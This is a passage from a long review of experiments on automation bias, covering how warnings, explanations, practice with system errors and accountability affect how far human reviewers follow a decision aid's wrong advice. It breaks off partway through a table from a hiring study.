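Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested two warnings, an error rate and a general notice, in three experiments. Participants played clinicians diagnosing a fictitious disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and whichever colour had more cells determined whether the sample was positive or negative. The researchers excluded anyone who could not learn this rule during practice, so the remaining participants could do the task without help.

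A simulated AI then recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 samples. It misdiagnosed the ten samples with one particular mix of cells, which was 40% dark and 60% light in Experiment 1 and 60% dark and 40% light in the later experiments. The recommendation appeared above the picture of the sample, so participants could compare the two. Afterwards, they classified 25 more samples without the AI, which tested whether they had learned to make the same mistake.

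The 175 university students in Experiment 1 heard that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The researchers rounded these figures from a true error rate of 17%. Experiment 2 recruited 198 people online. About half read a general notice that AI systems are fallible, may be biased and can make wrong recommendations. The rest read only that such systems can help reduce human error. Experiment 3 repeated Experiment 2 with new participants and added a group who read the notice but never had the AI's help.

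The table gives average error rates on three sets of samples. The middle column covers samples where the dark and light cells were just as closely balanced, but the AI was right.

| Group | People | Samples the AI got wrong | Equally close samples it got right | The first kind again, with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp. 1, "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Exp. 1, "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 6% | 13% |
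| Exp. 1, no information | 59 | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| Exp. 2, general notice | 100 | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| Exp. 2, no notice | 98 | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| Exp. 3, general notice | 81 | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| Exp. 3, no notice | 84 | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| Exp. 3, notice but no AI | 78 | 4% | 13% | 6% |

In Experiment 1, students who heard "20% wrong" followed bad recommendations less than half as often as students who heard nothing. The evidence is weaker than these averages suggest, because when Vicente and Matute split the ten bad recommendations into two blocks of five, the groups differed significantly only in the second block. By then the uninformed students had started to follow the AI more often, while the "20% wrong" group had stayed about as cautious as before. The message may have kept students from becoming complacent without making much difference at the start. With the AI off, no two groups differed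 significantly.

Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the AI's errors protects people better than stressing its accuracy. Their results don't establish this, because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly at any stage. Only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the uninformed students, but the "80% correct" group's average lay between those of the other two.

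Vicente and Matute summarise earlier research on whether it matters if reviewers are told a system's error rate or its accuracy, and the results are mixed. Kim and Song found that people accepted less of an AI's advice when they were told either figure than when they were told neither, but that it made no difference which one they were told. Lacson and colleagues did find an effect of wording when people searched for a target letter among other letters. An employer who has decided to publish a figure may as well publish the error rate, but choosing it over accuracy is unlikely to make much difference.

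More surprisingly, the uninformed students followed bad advice most often even though their final estimate of the error rate, 22%, was closer to the truth than the 27% estimated by the "20% wrong" group or the 35% estimated by the "80% correct" group. The students in the flight study had also obeyed an aid that they underrated. The uninformed students seem to have needed an early prompt to compare the AI's recommendations with the pictures more than they needed a fact about the AI.

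That would explain why the general notice, which contained no figure, worked about as well in Experiment 2. It cut errors on the AI's bad recommendations from 30% to 17%, and most of the benefit remained when the AI was off.

The notice also didn't make people suspicious of every recommendation. On the equally close samples where the AI was right, both groups made errors 6% of the time. If we treat each group's averages as the rates of a single reviewer, sensitivity (d′) was about 2.5 with the notice and 2.1 without it. The threshold for rejecting advice was also lower with the notice, at about 0.3 instead of 0.5, but the additional rejections were of wrong recommendations. Participants could identify these without any hint about which samples the AI got wrong because the evidence was in the picture. A caseworker rarely has such plain evidence, so the same notice might only make her more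 suspicious.

In Experiment 3, the same notice made almost no difference while the AI was on. People who had read it followed 32% of the bad recommendations, compared with 35% for those who had not. Experiments 2 and 3 used the same notice and nearly the same procedure, so it is reasonable to combine them. Together they suggest that the notice probably helps, but perhaps not by much, since people who read it follow about eight fewer of every hundred bad recommendations, with a margin of error of about seven.

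Participants who worked without the AI did far better on these samples, getting only 4% wrong. The AI helped people with the equally close samples that it got right, of which the unaided group got 13% wrong. But over all 60 samples, people with the AI made about four errors each, whether or not they had read the notice, while people without the AI made about two. In the flight study, the aid raised overall accuracy despite the errors it caused. In this study, the participants were better than the AI to begin with, and removing it would have helped them more than the notice did.

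Vicente and Matute still see a benefit in Experiment 3 once the AI was off, because people who had read the notice no longer made significantly more errors than those who had never used the AI, whereas people who had not read it did. But as in Experiment 1, the relevant comparison is between those who had read the notice and those who hadn't, and their error rates (15% and 24%) did not differ significantly.

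All of these participants were laypeople, but medical training may not protect people much. Vicente et al. (2025) gave a similar task to 86 medical students. Those helped by the AI made more errors than a control group on the type of sample it got wrong, and kept doing so after it stopped advising them.

### How people use an error rate

The only legitimate use of an overall error rate is to help a reviewer decide how much evidence she needs before rejecting the system's output. The rarer its errors, the stronger the evidence should be. But people can misapply the figure. Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, describe a laboratory study by Wiegmann in which some participants matched their rate of agreement to an automated aid's stated reliability, accepting about 80% of its recommendations if they heard it was 80% reliable.

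Accepting recommendations only as often as the aid is right works badly for someone who cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones. Suppose there are two possible answers, the aid is right 80% of the time, and a person accepts 80% of its recommendations at random. She will be right when she accepts a correct recommendation (0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases) or rejects a wrong one (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), for a total of 68%. She would have been right 80% of the time if she had accepted everything.

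The same strategy does proportionally more damage when the software is more accurate. A caseworker who hears that 5% of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and overturns 50 at random, will correct two or three errors and create about 47 new ones. The agency ends up with 95 wrong decisions instead of 50. Because of Wiegmann's result, Woroch and colleagues described their tool's reliability to participants in words rather than percentages.

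Numbers can be more useful when the question is how cautious to be. Some armies have considered rifle-mounted devices that send a signal to a transponder on another soldier's helmet. A reply identifies a friend, but no reply could mean either an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed, so a soldier needs some idea of how often each occurs. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) simulated this task and told some participants how reliable the device was. Those participants relied on it more appropriately than the others, as measured by how their readiness to shoot changed with its feedback.

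The disclosure therefore helped people choose a better threshold, which can prevent deaths, but it could not show them which silent figure was the friend. For that they would need other information, such as a uniform or a known position.

Any published error rate also has to apply to the cases being reviewed. Developers usually measure accuracy on examples they kept back when building the system. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* treats this stated accuracy and the accuracy people observe in practice as separate influences on trust, and the two can easily differ. If a new law changes who may claim a benefit, last year's 5% error rate may be a poor guide to this year's decisions. An agency that gives reviewers an error rate should keep measuring it.

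### Why an explanation can excuse errors

People who understand why a system fails do not always use it more carefully, as Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) found in *The role of trust in automation reliance*. In three studies, students at Cameron University looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post in Oklahoma, and decided whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer.

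The students considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err. This explanation increased their trust in the aid and reliance on it, even when that trust was unwarranted.

An unexplained error gives reviewers little idea of what is wrong with the aid. A student who sees it report a soldier on an empty hillside may reasonably wonder whether it can detect soldiers at all, and she trusts it less on every slide. If she then learns that it can mistake a shadow for a human figure, the error seems limited to one kind of slide, and forgivable, because a person might have made the same mistake. But the explanation does not tell her how common such shadows are, or whether the aid has other faults.

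She should trust the aid more after hearing this only if she can recognize the cases it gets wrong. The aid might be wrong on 20 of 100 slides, always because of a shadow. If she can spot the misleading shadows, she can check those slides herself and safely accept the aid's answer on the others. Otherwise, the aid is still wrong on one slide in five as far as she can tell, and the explanation has made her doubt it less without giving her a better reason to follow it.

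Students who abandoned a good aid after a few errors were under-relying on it, and the explanation counteracted that. An employer might want this effect if the aid is reliable, but the same explanation produces over-reliance when the aid is poor. An instructor who explains why a system errs should therefore also say how often it errs and show trainees how to recognise the errors.

Explanations do not always make people trust a system more, but they can also fail to prevent automation bias. In an experiment by Vered and colleagues (2023), cited by Vicente and Matute, participants learned about an AI's limitations and possible sources of error and knew they could overrule it, but still followed its incorrect recommendations.

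A broader approach is to teach people how such systems work in general. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions*, studied how this kind of teaching affects laypeople's reliance on a model. A short lesson on machine learning might explain, for example, that a model tends to do worse on cases unlike those it was trained on.

That principle is true of most systems, but a caseworker can act on it only if she knows which claims differ from those used to train her agency's software. If the developers trained it mainly on claims from people with a single employer, she should look harder at a claim from someone with three part-time jobs. Without that detail, the lesson is only a general notice with a good explanation. A fair test would compare how much people rely on the software for claims that resemble its training data and for claims that don't,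 because a lesson that reduced reliance equally for both would have taught only distrust.

### Teaching people when the system is unreliable

Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman proposed in the 1990s that training should help people match their trust in a decision aid to the situation, instead of forming one overall opinion of it. In theory, this is the most promising of the four messages, as the example of the seasonal workers suggests, but few studies have tested it and their results are mixed.

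Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, tested the idea with air traffic controllers. In a simulation, the controllers used an automated tool to help them find conflicts, meaning aircraft on course to come too close to each other. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so when certain aircraft deviated from their flight plans. One group received a small amount of training about this weakness beforehand.

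The trained controllers trusted the tool less in the scenarios where it was weaker, so they had evidently learned the lesson, but they performed no better overall than the untrained group. They were more likely to report both real conflicts and false ones, which Masalonis describes as a shift in bias. They had lowered their threshold for reporting a conflict without getting better at telling the two apart. That could still be worthwhile in air traffic control, because a false alarm usually does much less harm than a collision.

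The trained controllers also reported that they generally accepted the tool's judgements without question more often. This was mostly appropriate because the tool was usually right. Training about conditions is also meant to have this effect, since people who know where a system is weak can save effort elsewhere. But if the trainer's list of weaknesses is incomplete, people may check least where nobody has yet noticed a problem. The caseworker faced this danger with the 18 errors outside the seasonal claims.

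Woroch and colleagues got a more encouraging result in an experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Sixteen people with no experience of managing air traffic flow had to reroute flights around severe weather. In each scenario, they had four minutes to choose new routes for five aircraft, based on each route's weather, congestion and delay. They could look up any route's details, but each lookup took three seconds. They also had to monitor airspace and record messages, duties which the researchers made light in some scenarios and heavy in others.

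In most scenarios, a tool recommended either one route or three. A good version of the tool usually included the best route, and a poor version never did. When the poor version recommended a single route, however, it was still always the second or third best of six. All participants learned and practised the task, but only half were also taught how the tool arrived at its recommendations and when these would be reliable, which told them why and under what conditions it erred.

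The additional training made no difference in scenarios without the tool, so it had not simply made people better at rerouting. With the tool, the two groups performed similarly when their other duties were light, but the group with the additional training did better when those duties were heavy. Woroch and colleagues think that people with enough time could compare the routes themselves and hardly needed to know when the tool was weak. They think the training helped people under pressure because they had to judge a recommendation without looking up the alternatives.

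This result suggests more strongly than the controllers' results that people learned when to doubt the system, because extra suspicion alone would have led them to spend limited time on lookups. But a higher score could have come from accepting good recommendations faster, avoiding poor ones, or both. The finding also needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because each group had only eight people.

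The participants were also novices, and several worked in the FAA's human factors laboratory. Woroch and colleagues expect experienced traffic managers to use the tool differently. They suggest that training for these managers might focus on situations they rarely encounter and those where the tool can find a solution faster than they can. An experienced manager may know the routes well enough to recognise a poor recommendation on an ordinary day, but has had little chance to learn what the tool does in an unusual storm.

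## Letting reviewers experience system errors during training

People may check an automated system too little because checking has never turned up an error. A caseworker who opens the payslips behind fifty fraud flags and finds the software right every time has good reason to open fewer the following week, and may open fewer still if nothing goes wrong then. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes this as a feedback loop and proposes that errors start an opposite loop. An error lowers the person's trust, so she checks more, and one error has a stronger effect than one correct answer. An instructor could therefore let trainees experience a few errors during practice, where they do no harm.

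*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey co-wrote, concluded that complacency "cannot be overcome with simple practice", and practice with a system that never fails might even make it worse. Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran a series of experiments on practice that includes system failures.

### The simulated life-support plant

Participants in Berlin supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. The system regulated oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions automatically, but occasionally a valve leaked or stuck, or a sensor failed. An automated aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The right repair fixed the fault in a minute, but the system kept malfunctioning if participants chose a wrong one. Participants also had to record a reading every minute and click on an icon that appeared at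 random.

Before using the aid, the participants spent a session of about four hours learning to diagnose faults without it. Like the students in the flight study, they had the skill to catch the aid's mistakes, and they could see the evidence on the plant's gauges.

Each gauge stayed blank until a participant clicked on it, and the reading disappeared after ten seconds. The computer recorded every click. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey describe the scoring in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. For each diagnosis, the researchers worked out which readings a person would need to verify it, then calculated what share of them the participant opened before ordering the repair. A participant who opened three of the four readings needed scored 0.75, and one who accepted the diagnosis without any check scored 0. The 2012 experiments counted only the readings that were strictly necessary,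 which is probably one reason their scores are higher.

This score measures complacency directly, but a person can open a gauge without taking in what it shows.

### Practice with wrong diagnoses

The group told all 24 participants in its first training experiment that the aid could fail. During practice, the aid gave some participants wrong diagnoses and gave the others only correct ones. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked the aid's later diagnoses significantly more thoroughly, but the training did not completely eliminate complacency.

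It is much harder to tell whether they also made fewer commission errors. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants followed the aid when it later gave a wrong diagnosis, which is only five people. If the two groups were the same size, chance could easily have split those five errors four to one, and only a split of five to none would have been convincing.

Bahner and colleagues also found that, while the aid was silent, participants who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked the plant no more than the others did. They had apparently learned to question the aid's diagnoses but still relied on it to raise the alarm. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so they ran another experiment to test the reverse case.

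### Practice with missed alarms

Bahner and colleagues recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. All of them heard that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid failed to announce two of the ten faults in training. After each 20-minute practice run, the experimenter told them how well they had detected the faults. The other half trained with an aid that announced all ten.

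Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Warning only | Warning and two missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Did not catch the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Did not catch the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
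| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Both groups had heard the same warning, so the experiment shows the effect of adding experience to a warning. That effect was large at the first missed alarm. The percentages correspond to eight of the ten students who had only the warning and two of the eleven who also had the training.

By the second missed alarm, the difference had almost disappeared. The students who had trained with a reliable aid had now experienced a real failure, and they seem to have learned about as much from it as the others had learned from training. This evidence suggests that practice with failures mainly protects people against the first error they meet after a run of correct output. That could be valuable in a power station, where the first failure may be a disaster. It may be even more valuable at a benefits agency, where a caseworker may never find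 out about the fraudulent claims that the software failed to flag and so cannot learn from them.

The training had no visible effect on commission errors. About three-quarters of each group followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, even though every student had recently worked through two missed alarms and half had experienced two more in training.

People seem to learn only about the kind of failure they have met. A caseworker who trains on claims that fraud software flagged wrongly may start to read the payslips in flagged files, but the training gives her no reason to check the unflagged ones. Bahner and colleagues regard this narrow learning as desirable in itself, since someone who distrusts only the unreliable part of a system is judging it well. They also recommend that training include a failure of each of the system's functions, though instructors can demonstrate only failures that somebody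 has already thought of.

However, Bahner and colleagues mention an experiment by Muir and Moray (1996), also in process control, in which distrust of one function did spread to others. Bahner and colleagues' own evidence for narrow learning is also weaker than the table suggests, because a comparison of 23 people is very imprecise. Training reduced errors at the first missed alarm by 62 percentage points, but the true reduction could plausibly be from about 20 to 80 points. Two groups of eleven or twelve could also easily have similar rates of commission errors by chance, even if training really cut those errors from 74% to 40%. The similar rates therefore don't show that training had no effect on commission errors, although the sample was large enough to detect the very large effect on missed alarms.

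A later experiment with 45 people somewhat strengthens the case for narrow learning. They trained for three and a half hours on a similar simulation, with an aid that either worked perfectly, gave wrong diagnoses or missed faults. A week later, they all encountered both kinds of failure. Automation bias was very high among people who had trained with missed faults and then received a wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses also led to many more errors than missed faults. If an organisation has time to practise only one kind of failure, wrong recommendations may therefore be the better choice, at least for systems like this one.

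### First and second failures

The largest of the Berlin experiments examined how one early error affects the way people handle the next. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey first reported it in a conference paper, *Misuse of automation*, and it became the second experiment in the 2012 article. The participants were 88 engineering students who had passed a 45-minute test of diagnosing faults by themselves. They practised briefly with an aid that made no mistakes, and were told that it was highly reliable but not perfect and that they should always check it.

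In the main session, the aid gave half the students a wrong first diagnosis. It then gave every student a run of correct diagnoses, either five in half an hour or twenty in two hours, and then a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that last diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the last one | No early error | Early error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
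| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Experiencing an early system error cut reviewers' commission errors by about three-quarters overall. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because there were only eleven commission errors in total, and the true reduction could be anywhere from 2 to 30 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap this large just under 5% of the time, according to an exact test, which suits such small counts better than the test Manzey and colleagues used.

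Nearly all of the benefit came from the half-hour sessions. After two hours, three students who had not seen an early error followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two who had, which is no real difference. The effect may have worn off as correct diagnoses accumulated, or the numbers may be too small to show it.

The records of what students checked suggest that the effect of an early error had not worn off. In the two-hour sessions, students who had met an early error opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others, and the gap did not shrink significantly over time. Manzey and colleagues conclude that one failure has a lasting effect on checking. This is a fair reading of the records, but they show only that the extra checking lasted for two hours. It is unclear from the students' final decisions how much the extra checking helped them by then.

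Trust dropped sharply after the early error and recovered slowly as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but it never reached the level of the students who had seen no error. A second error lowered it again, but by less. Checking stayed high while trust recovered, so an employer who used a trust questionnaire to time reviewers' refresher training might schedule it too early.

The idea that an aid's correct answers gradually make people careless received less support. Students' trust in the aid rose while it worked well, but they did not open significantly fewer of the necessary readings. Those who had seen twenty correct diagnoses did not make more errors than those who had seen five. Two hours may be too short for carelessness to develop, and Manzey and colleagues point out that it usually takes months or years in real workplaces.

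Evidence over longer periods is scarce. In the experiment with the one-week delay, groups that were trained differently trusted the system to different degrees, but these differences disappeared during the three-hour test. That may be because everyone met the same failures in the test. If so, people again learned about as much from one live error as they had from the training. None of these experiments shows how a reviewer behaves six months after training if the system has made no noticeable mistakes since.

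### People who checked and still followed the aid

More checking helps only if people notice evidence that the aid is wrong. In the first of their 2012 experiments, Manzey and colleagues gave 42 students an aid that worked correctly for about two hours and then made one wrong diagnosis. Eighteen students followed it, and 11 of them had first opened every reading they needed to tell that it was wrong. The evidence was clear enough that 13 of the 14 students who worked without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly.

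The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, as if they had noticed something odd. Those who followed the diagnosis spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students still carried out the checks but had stopped paying attention to what they saw.

They tested this in the experiment with 88 students by stopping the simulation as soon as each student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, then asking what the gauges had shown. Of the eleven students who accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them but could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of these four remembered a normal flow of nitrogen, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when the flow had been much lower. The remaining student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could not clearly explain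 why he had followed it anyway.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish people who never consult the contrary evidence from people who are aware of it but follow the system. Four of the eleven students fit neither group, because they had consulted the evidence without becoming aware of it. The false memories also resemble the airline pilots' phantom memories of an engine fire.

An instructor who counts only how many files trainees open would give these students full marks. She could instead ask trainees to write down the income shown on the payslips before they approve or reject the software's decision. Trainees who have to copy out a figure are less likely to glance past it, and the instructor can check whether they read it correctly. The Berlin group did not test such an exercise.

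### Why trainees need to know which answers were wrong

Trainees can learn from an error only if they find out about it. The Berlin students found out quickly, because either the experimenter reviewed their performance with them or the warning light stayed on after a wrong repair.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered questions with advice from a large language model. They learned the correct answer after each question, and within a few rounds they began to adjust their reliance on the model to its accuracy. But according to the article, such feedback may be unusual in real life. People tend to ask chatbots about things they don't already know, so they have trouble spotting errors. A bad outcome may also come much later and have several possible causes. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on a job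 application and is rejected can't tell whether the advice was to blame.

A caseworker who wrongly stops a payment may not learn of the mistake until the claimant appeals, and many claimants never do. If training includes software errors but does not reveal them, trainees will count each error they miss as another case in which the software was right. Practice cases therefore need known correct answers, which trainees need to see soon after they decide.

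Trainees also need to encounter enough errors. If an instructor picks ten real decisions at random from software that gets 5% of them wrong, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten contains an error. With twenty decisions, the chance is still 36%. Training with errors is therefore practical only if the instructor adds them on purpose, as Bahner and colleagues did when they made the aid miss two faults in ten. The system then appears much less reliable in training than the one trainees will use at work.

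### Algorithm aversion as a side effect

Practice with system errors could also cause algorithm aversion. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants chose whether to tie their rewards to the future forecasts of an algorithm or a less accurate human. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human.

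Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that people often cite this research as evidence of how frequently algorithms are used in general, but it is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err. Reviewers see algorithms err when they practice with system failures, so the finding applies more directly to this kind of training than to most uses of automation.

The Berlin experiments show little sign of this drawback, but they were not well suited to detecting it. They counted how many people followed a wrong diagnosis but did not report whether those who had experienced failures rejected more correct ones. The closest measure was the time taken to verify a diagnosis. In the two-hour sessions, students who had experienced an early error did not take significantly longer than the others, even though they opened more of the necessary readings.

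The two lines of research may disagree because they differ in whether people could check the automation's output. A student in the Berlin simulation who doubted a diagnosis could settle the matter by looking at the gauges. Someone who doubts a forecast cannot check it until the event happens, and can act on that doubt only by not using the forecast. A caseworker with a complete file is more like the student. A recruiter who has seen a program misjudge some applicants is more like the person with the forecast, because she cannot know how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Showing her the program's failures in training might only make her more suspicious, like the scepticism course in the invented example.

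Trainees' prior beliefs also matter. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* discusses research on people who think that automation either works perfectly or not at all. This belief predicted how far their trust fell after an error, whereas high expectations alone did not. An instructor might therefore limit the loss of trust by explaining before the first practice error that the software is imperfect but still useful. The Berlin students heard something similar, which may have helped them question the aid without giving up on it.

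People who first use automation when it performs poorly can keep distrusting it after it improves. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people worked with automation whose reliability changed over the session and received immediate feedback on their own performance. Their trust depended on how reliable the automation was at the start and did not follow the later changes. If an agency trains its caseworkers on a poor version of its software and then installs a better one, the caseworkers may keep treating the new version like the old one. The agency would need to repeat the practice with errors that the new version makes.

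Giving people some control may also help. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A caseworker who could correct one income figure and let the software recalculate the claim might be less inclined to dismiss its whole decision. But her changes could also make good output worse, so an employer would have to check them.

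The simplest precaution is to tell trainees that the practice errors are deliberately frequent. If the software makes errors in two of ten practice cases but only one in twenty cases at work, trainees should know both figures. The practice cases should also include correct decisions that look suspicious, such as one based on a large fall in income that the payslips confirm, so that the instructor can point out when a trainee rejects a correct decision.

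## Making reviewers accountable for their decisions

Reviewers who know how to check an automated system may still not do so if nobody will ask about the errors they miss. Accountability is meant to give them a reason to check. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) distinguishes accountability from responsibility. A caseworker is responsible for a claim if it is her job to decide it, and accountable for it if she must be ready to explain her decision to someone else.

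People who share a task often feel less responsible for it than they would alone, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Kupfer and colleagues point out that this also happens when people share a task with an automated system, and they then put less effort into the decision. A reviewer who expects to be questioned about a decision might put more effort into it.

Experiments on human judgement without computers gave some reason to think that accountability would help. Wilkins describes studies from the 1980s by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which people who expected to justify their judgements gave less weight to the first information they received. For a caseworker, that first information is often the software's flag.

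### Answering for the outcome or for the process

Accountability does not always help. Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, reviewed when it reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. They distinguish accountability for the outcome of a decision from accountability for the process that led to it. A caseworker who is accountable for outcomes answers for every wrong decision, however carefully she made it, while one who is accountable for process answers for how she decided, including which documents she opened and what she compared them with.

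When errors are rare, outcomes are a poor measure of one reviewer's diligence. If a caseworker approves 20 decisions without opening a file, an auditor may well find that all 20 are correct. Process accountability avoids rewarding this kind of luck, but people can follow the process without paying attention. Some students in the Berlin experiments opened every gauge they needed but didn't take in the readings.

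Many researchers have favoured process accountability, but the evidence is mixed. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports that it improved judgement on simple tasks, where each piece of evidence counted separately, but that the advantage did not extend to complex tasks, where the meaning of one piece depended on another. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), forecasters who answered for both process and outcome were more accurate than those who answered for process alone. Forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, but a benefits agency can hold caseworkers accountable for outcomes only on claims where it has established the correct answer.

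In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said accountability helps only when people know before deciding that they will answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

Each condition removes an easier alternative to thinking harder. People who know what their audience believes can agree with it, and people who have already committed to a position can look for arguments to defend it. A caseworker who reports to the manager who bought the software can guess which answer will please that manager. Wilkins notes that real audiences are rarely unknown. An agency might come closer to Tetlock's conditions by using an outside auditor who reads the file before learning what the software recommended.

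### Students who expected to answer for their performance

The main experimental evidence for accountability comes from *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which used the same kind of simulated flying task as Skitka's experiments for NASA. According to Kupfer and colleagues, automation bias fell when participants had to answer for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins reports that accountability reduced both omission and commission errors.

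Accountability reduced omission errors, whereas Skitka's warning about automation bias had no detectable effect on them. Students who are accountable for their overall performance have a reason to watch the gauges even when the aid gives no alert. These results come from separate experiments, though, so something else may explain the difference.

The effect of accountability probably depends a good deal on what reviewers are accountable for. Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy would have gained nothing by rejecting every directive, since most directives were correct. But a caseworker who is accountable only for the software errors she lets through can protect herself by overturning more decisions, including correct ones.

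Shah and Bliss (2017) also found a favourable result in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*. Their 52 students did a visual search task in simulated combat with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable, and some were accountable for their performance. Wilkins cites this experiment and the one from 2000 as evidence that accountability reduces errors. Wilkins found no other published studies of accountability in people working with automation, but missed an earlier experiment with professional pilots, which had a less encouraging result.

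In both studies that Wilkins found, a researcher was present during the task as an authority figure. A caseworker's manager is rarely in the room. Wilkins therefore had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner and no authority figure. Half expected an interview about their decisions afterwards, while the other half were told that nobody was collecting data.

The two groups differed significantly on three of eleven measures: the resources they shared, their own score and their partner's score. Their combined scores did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that people and automation did better together. The comparison is also hard to interpret, because people who believed that nobody was recording their performance may have tried less hard than usual. That could explain the differences even if expecting an interview had no effect.

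Wilkins adds that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, since most experiments are short. In a workplace, that probably depends on whether anyone follows through and asks reviewers to justify their decisions, because a caseworker who goes a year without being asked learns that she doesn't need to.

### Pilots who felt accountable

In 1998, Mosier and colleagues tested the effect of accountability on pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials. The pilots flew simulated routes that gave them opportunities to make omission and commission errors. Making some of them accountable had no significant effect on their performance.

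Mosier and colleagues then compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Those who felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were significantly more likely to check it against other information, and less likely to make errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had reported a similar pattern in two groups of participants. It describes accountability as a remedy, but its result also concerns people who felt accountable. The two papers have the same authors and may share data, so they may not be independent evidence.

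This correlation does not show that making pilots feel accountable would make them check more. The researchers randomly assigned the instruction, but not how accountable each pilot felt. A pilot who was already conscientious before the experiment may both feel more accountable and check the instruments more.

Suppose that 50 of 100 pilots are careful by habit and catch 80% of the automation's errors, while the other 50 catch 40%. Suppose also that 40 of the careful pilots say they feel accountable, but only 10 of the others do. The pilots who feel accountable will then catch 72% of errors on average, compared with 48% for the rest. That gap of 24 percentage points would appear even if feeling accountable had no effect on how many errors a pilot caught. In that case, an employer could use these answers to choose pilots who are more likely to be careful, but making the other pilots feel accountable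 would not help them catch more errors.

The causation could also run the other way. Pilots who had checked the automation and caught its errors may have been more willing afterwards to describe themselves as accountable. The researchers also made this comparison only after their planned one showed no effect, so the result is more likely to be due to chance than if they had predicted it in advance.

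The instruction may also have failed because the pilots already felt accountable. Airline pilots answer to their employer and to regulators, and they share the danger with their passengers. Skitka's group encountered a related problem, according to Kupfer and colleagues, because people in experiments expect someone to evaluate them whatever they are told. If the comparison group also expects to be evaluated, an experiment will underestimate the effect of accountability. An instruction might have more effect in an office where nobody has ever looked at individual reviews, but the pilot study offers no evidence for that.

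### Responsibility for hiring decisions

Kupfer and colleagues compared an instruction about responsibility with one about system errors. Their 93 participants, most of them students, acted as human resources staff choosing applicants for two jobs. For each job, they had up to ten minutes to select and rank five of ten applicants, using a screen that showed an AI system's suitability rating for each one.

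The system made three errors for each job. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise an Austrian academic title. Participants could detect these errors only by going beyond the opening screen to the applicants' individual pages, which led to further detail on education, abilities and personality, and then to a transcript of each applicant's conversation with a chatbot.

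Everyone read a general description of the screen. One group also read how the AI worked, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all relevant information. Another group read that European data protection law required them to verify the assessments, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

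| | General information only | System errors | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 | 33 | 32 |
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first job (of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second job (of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
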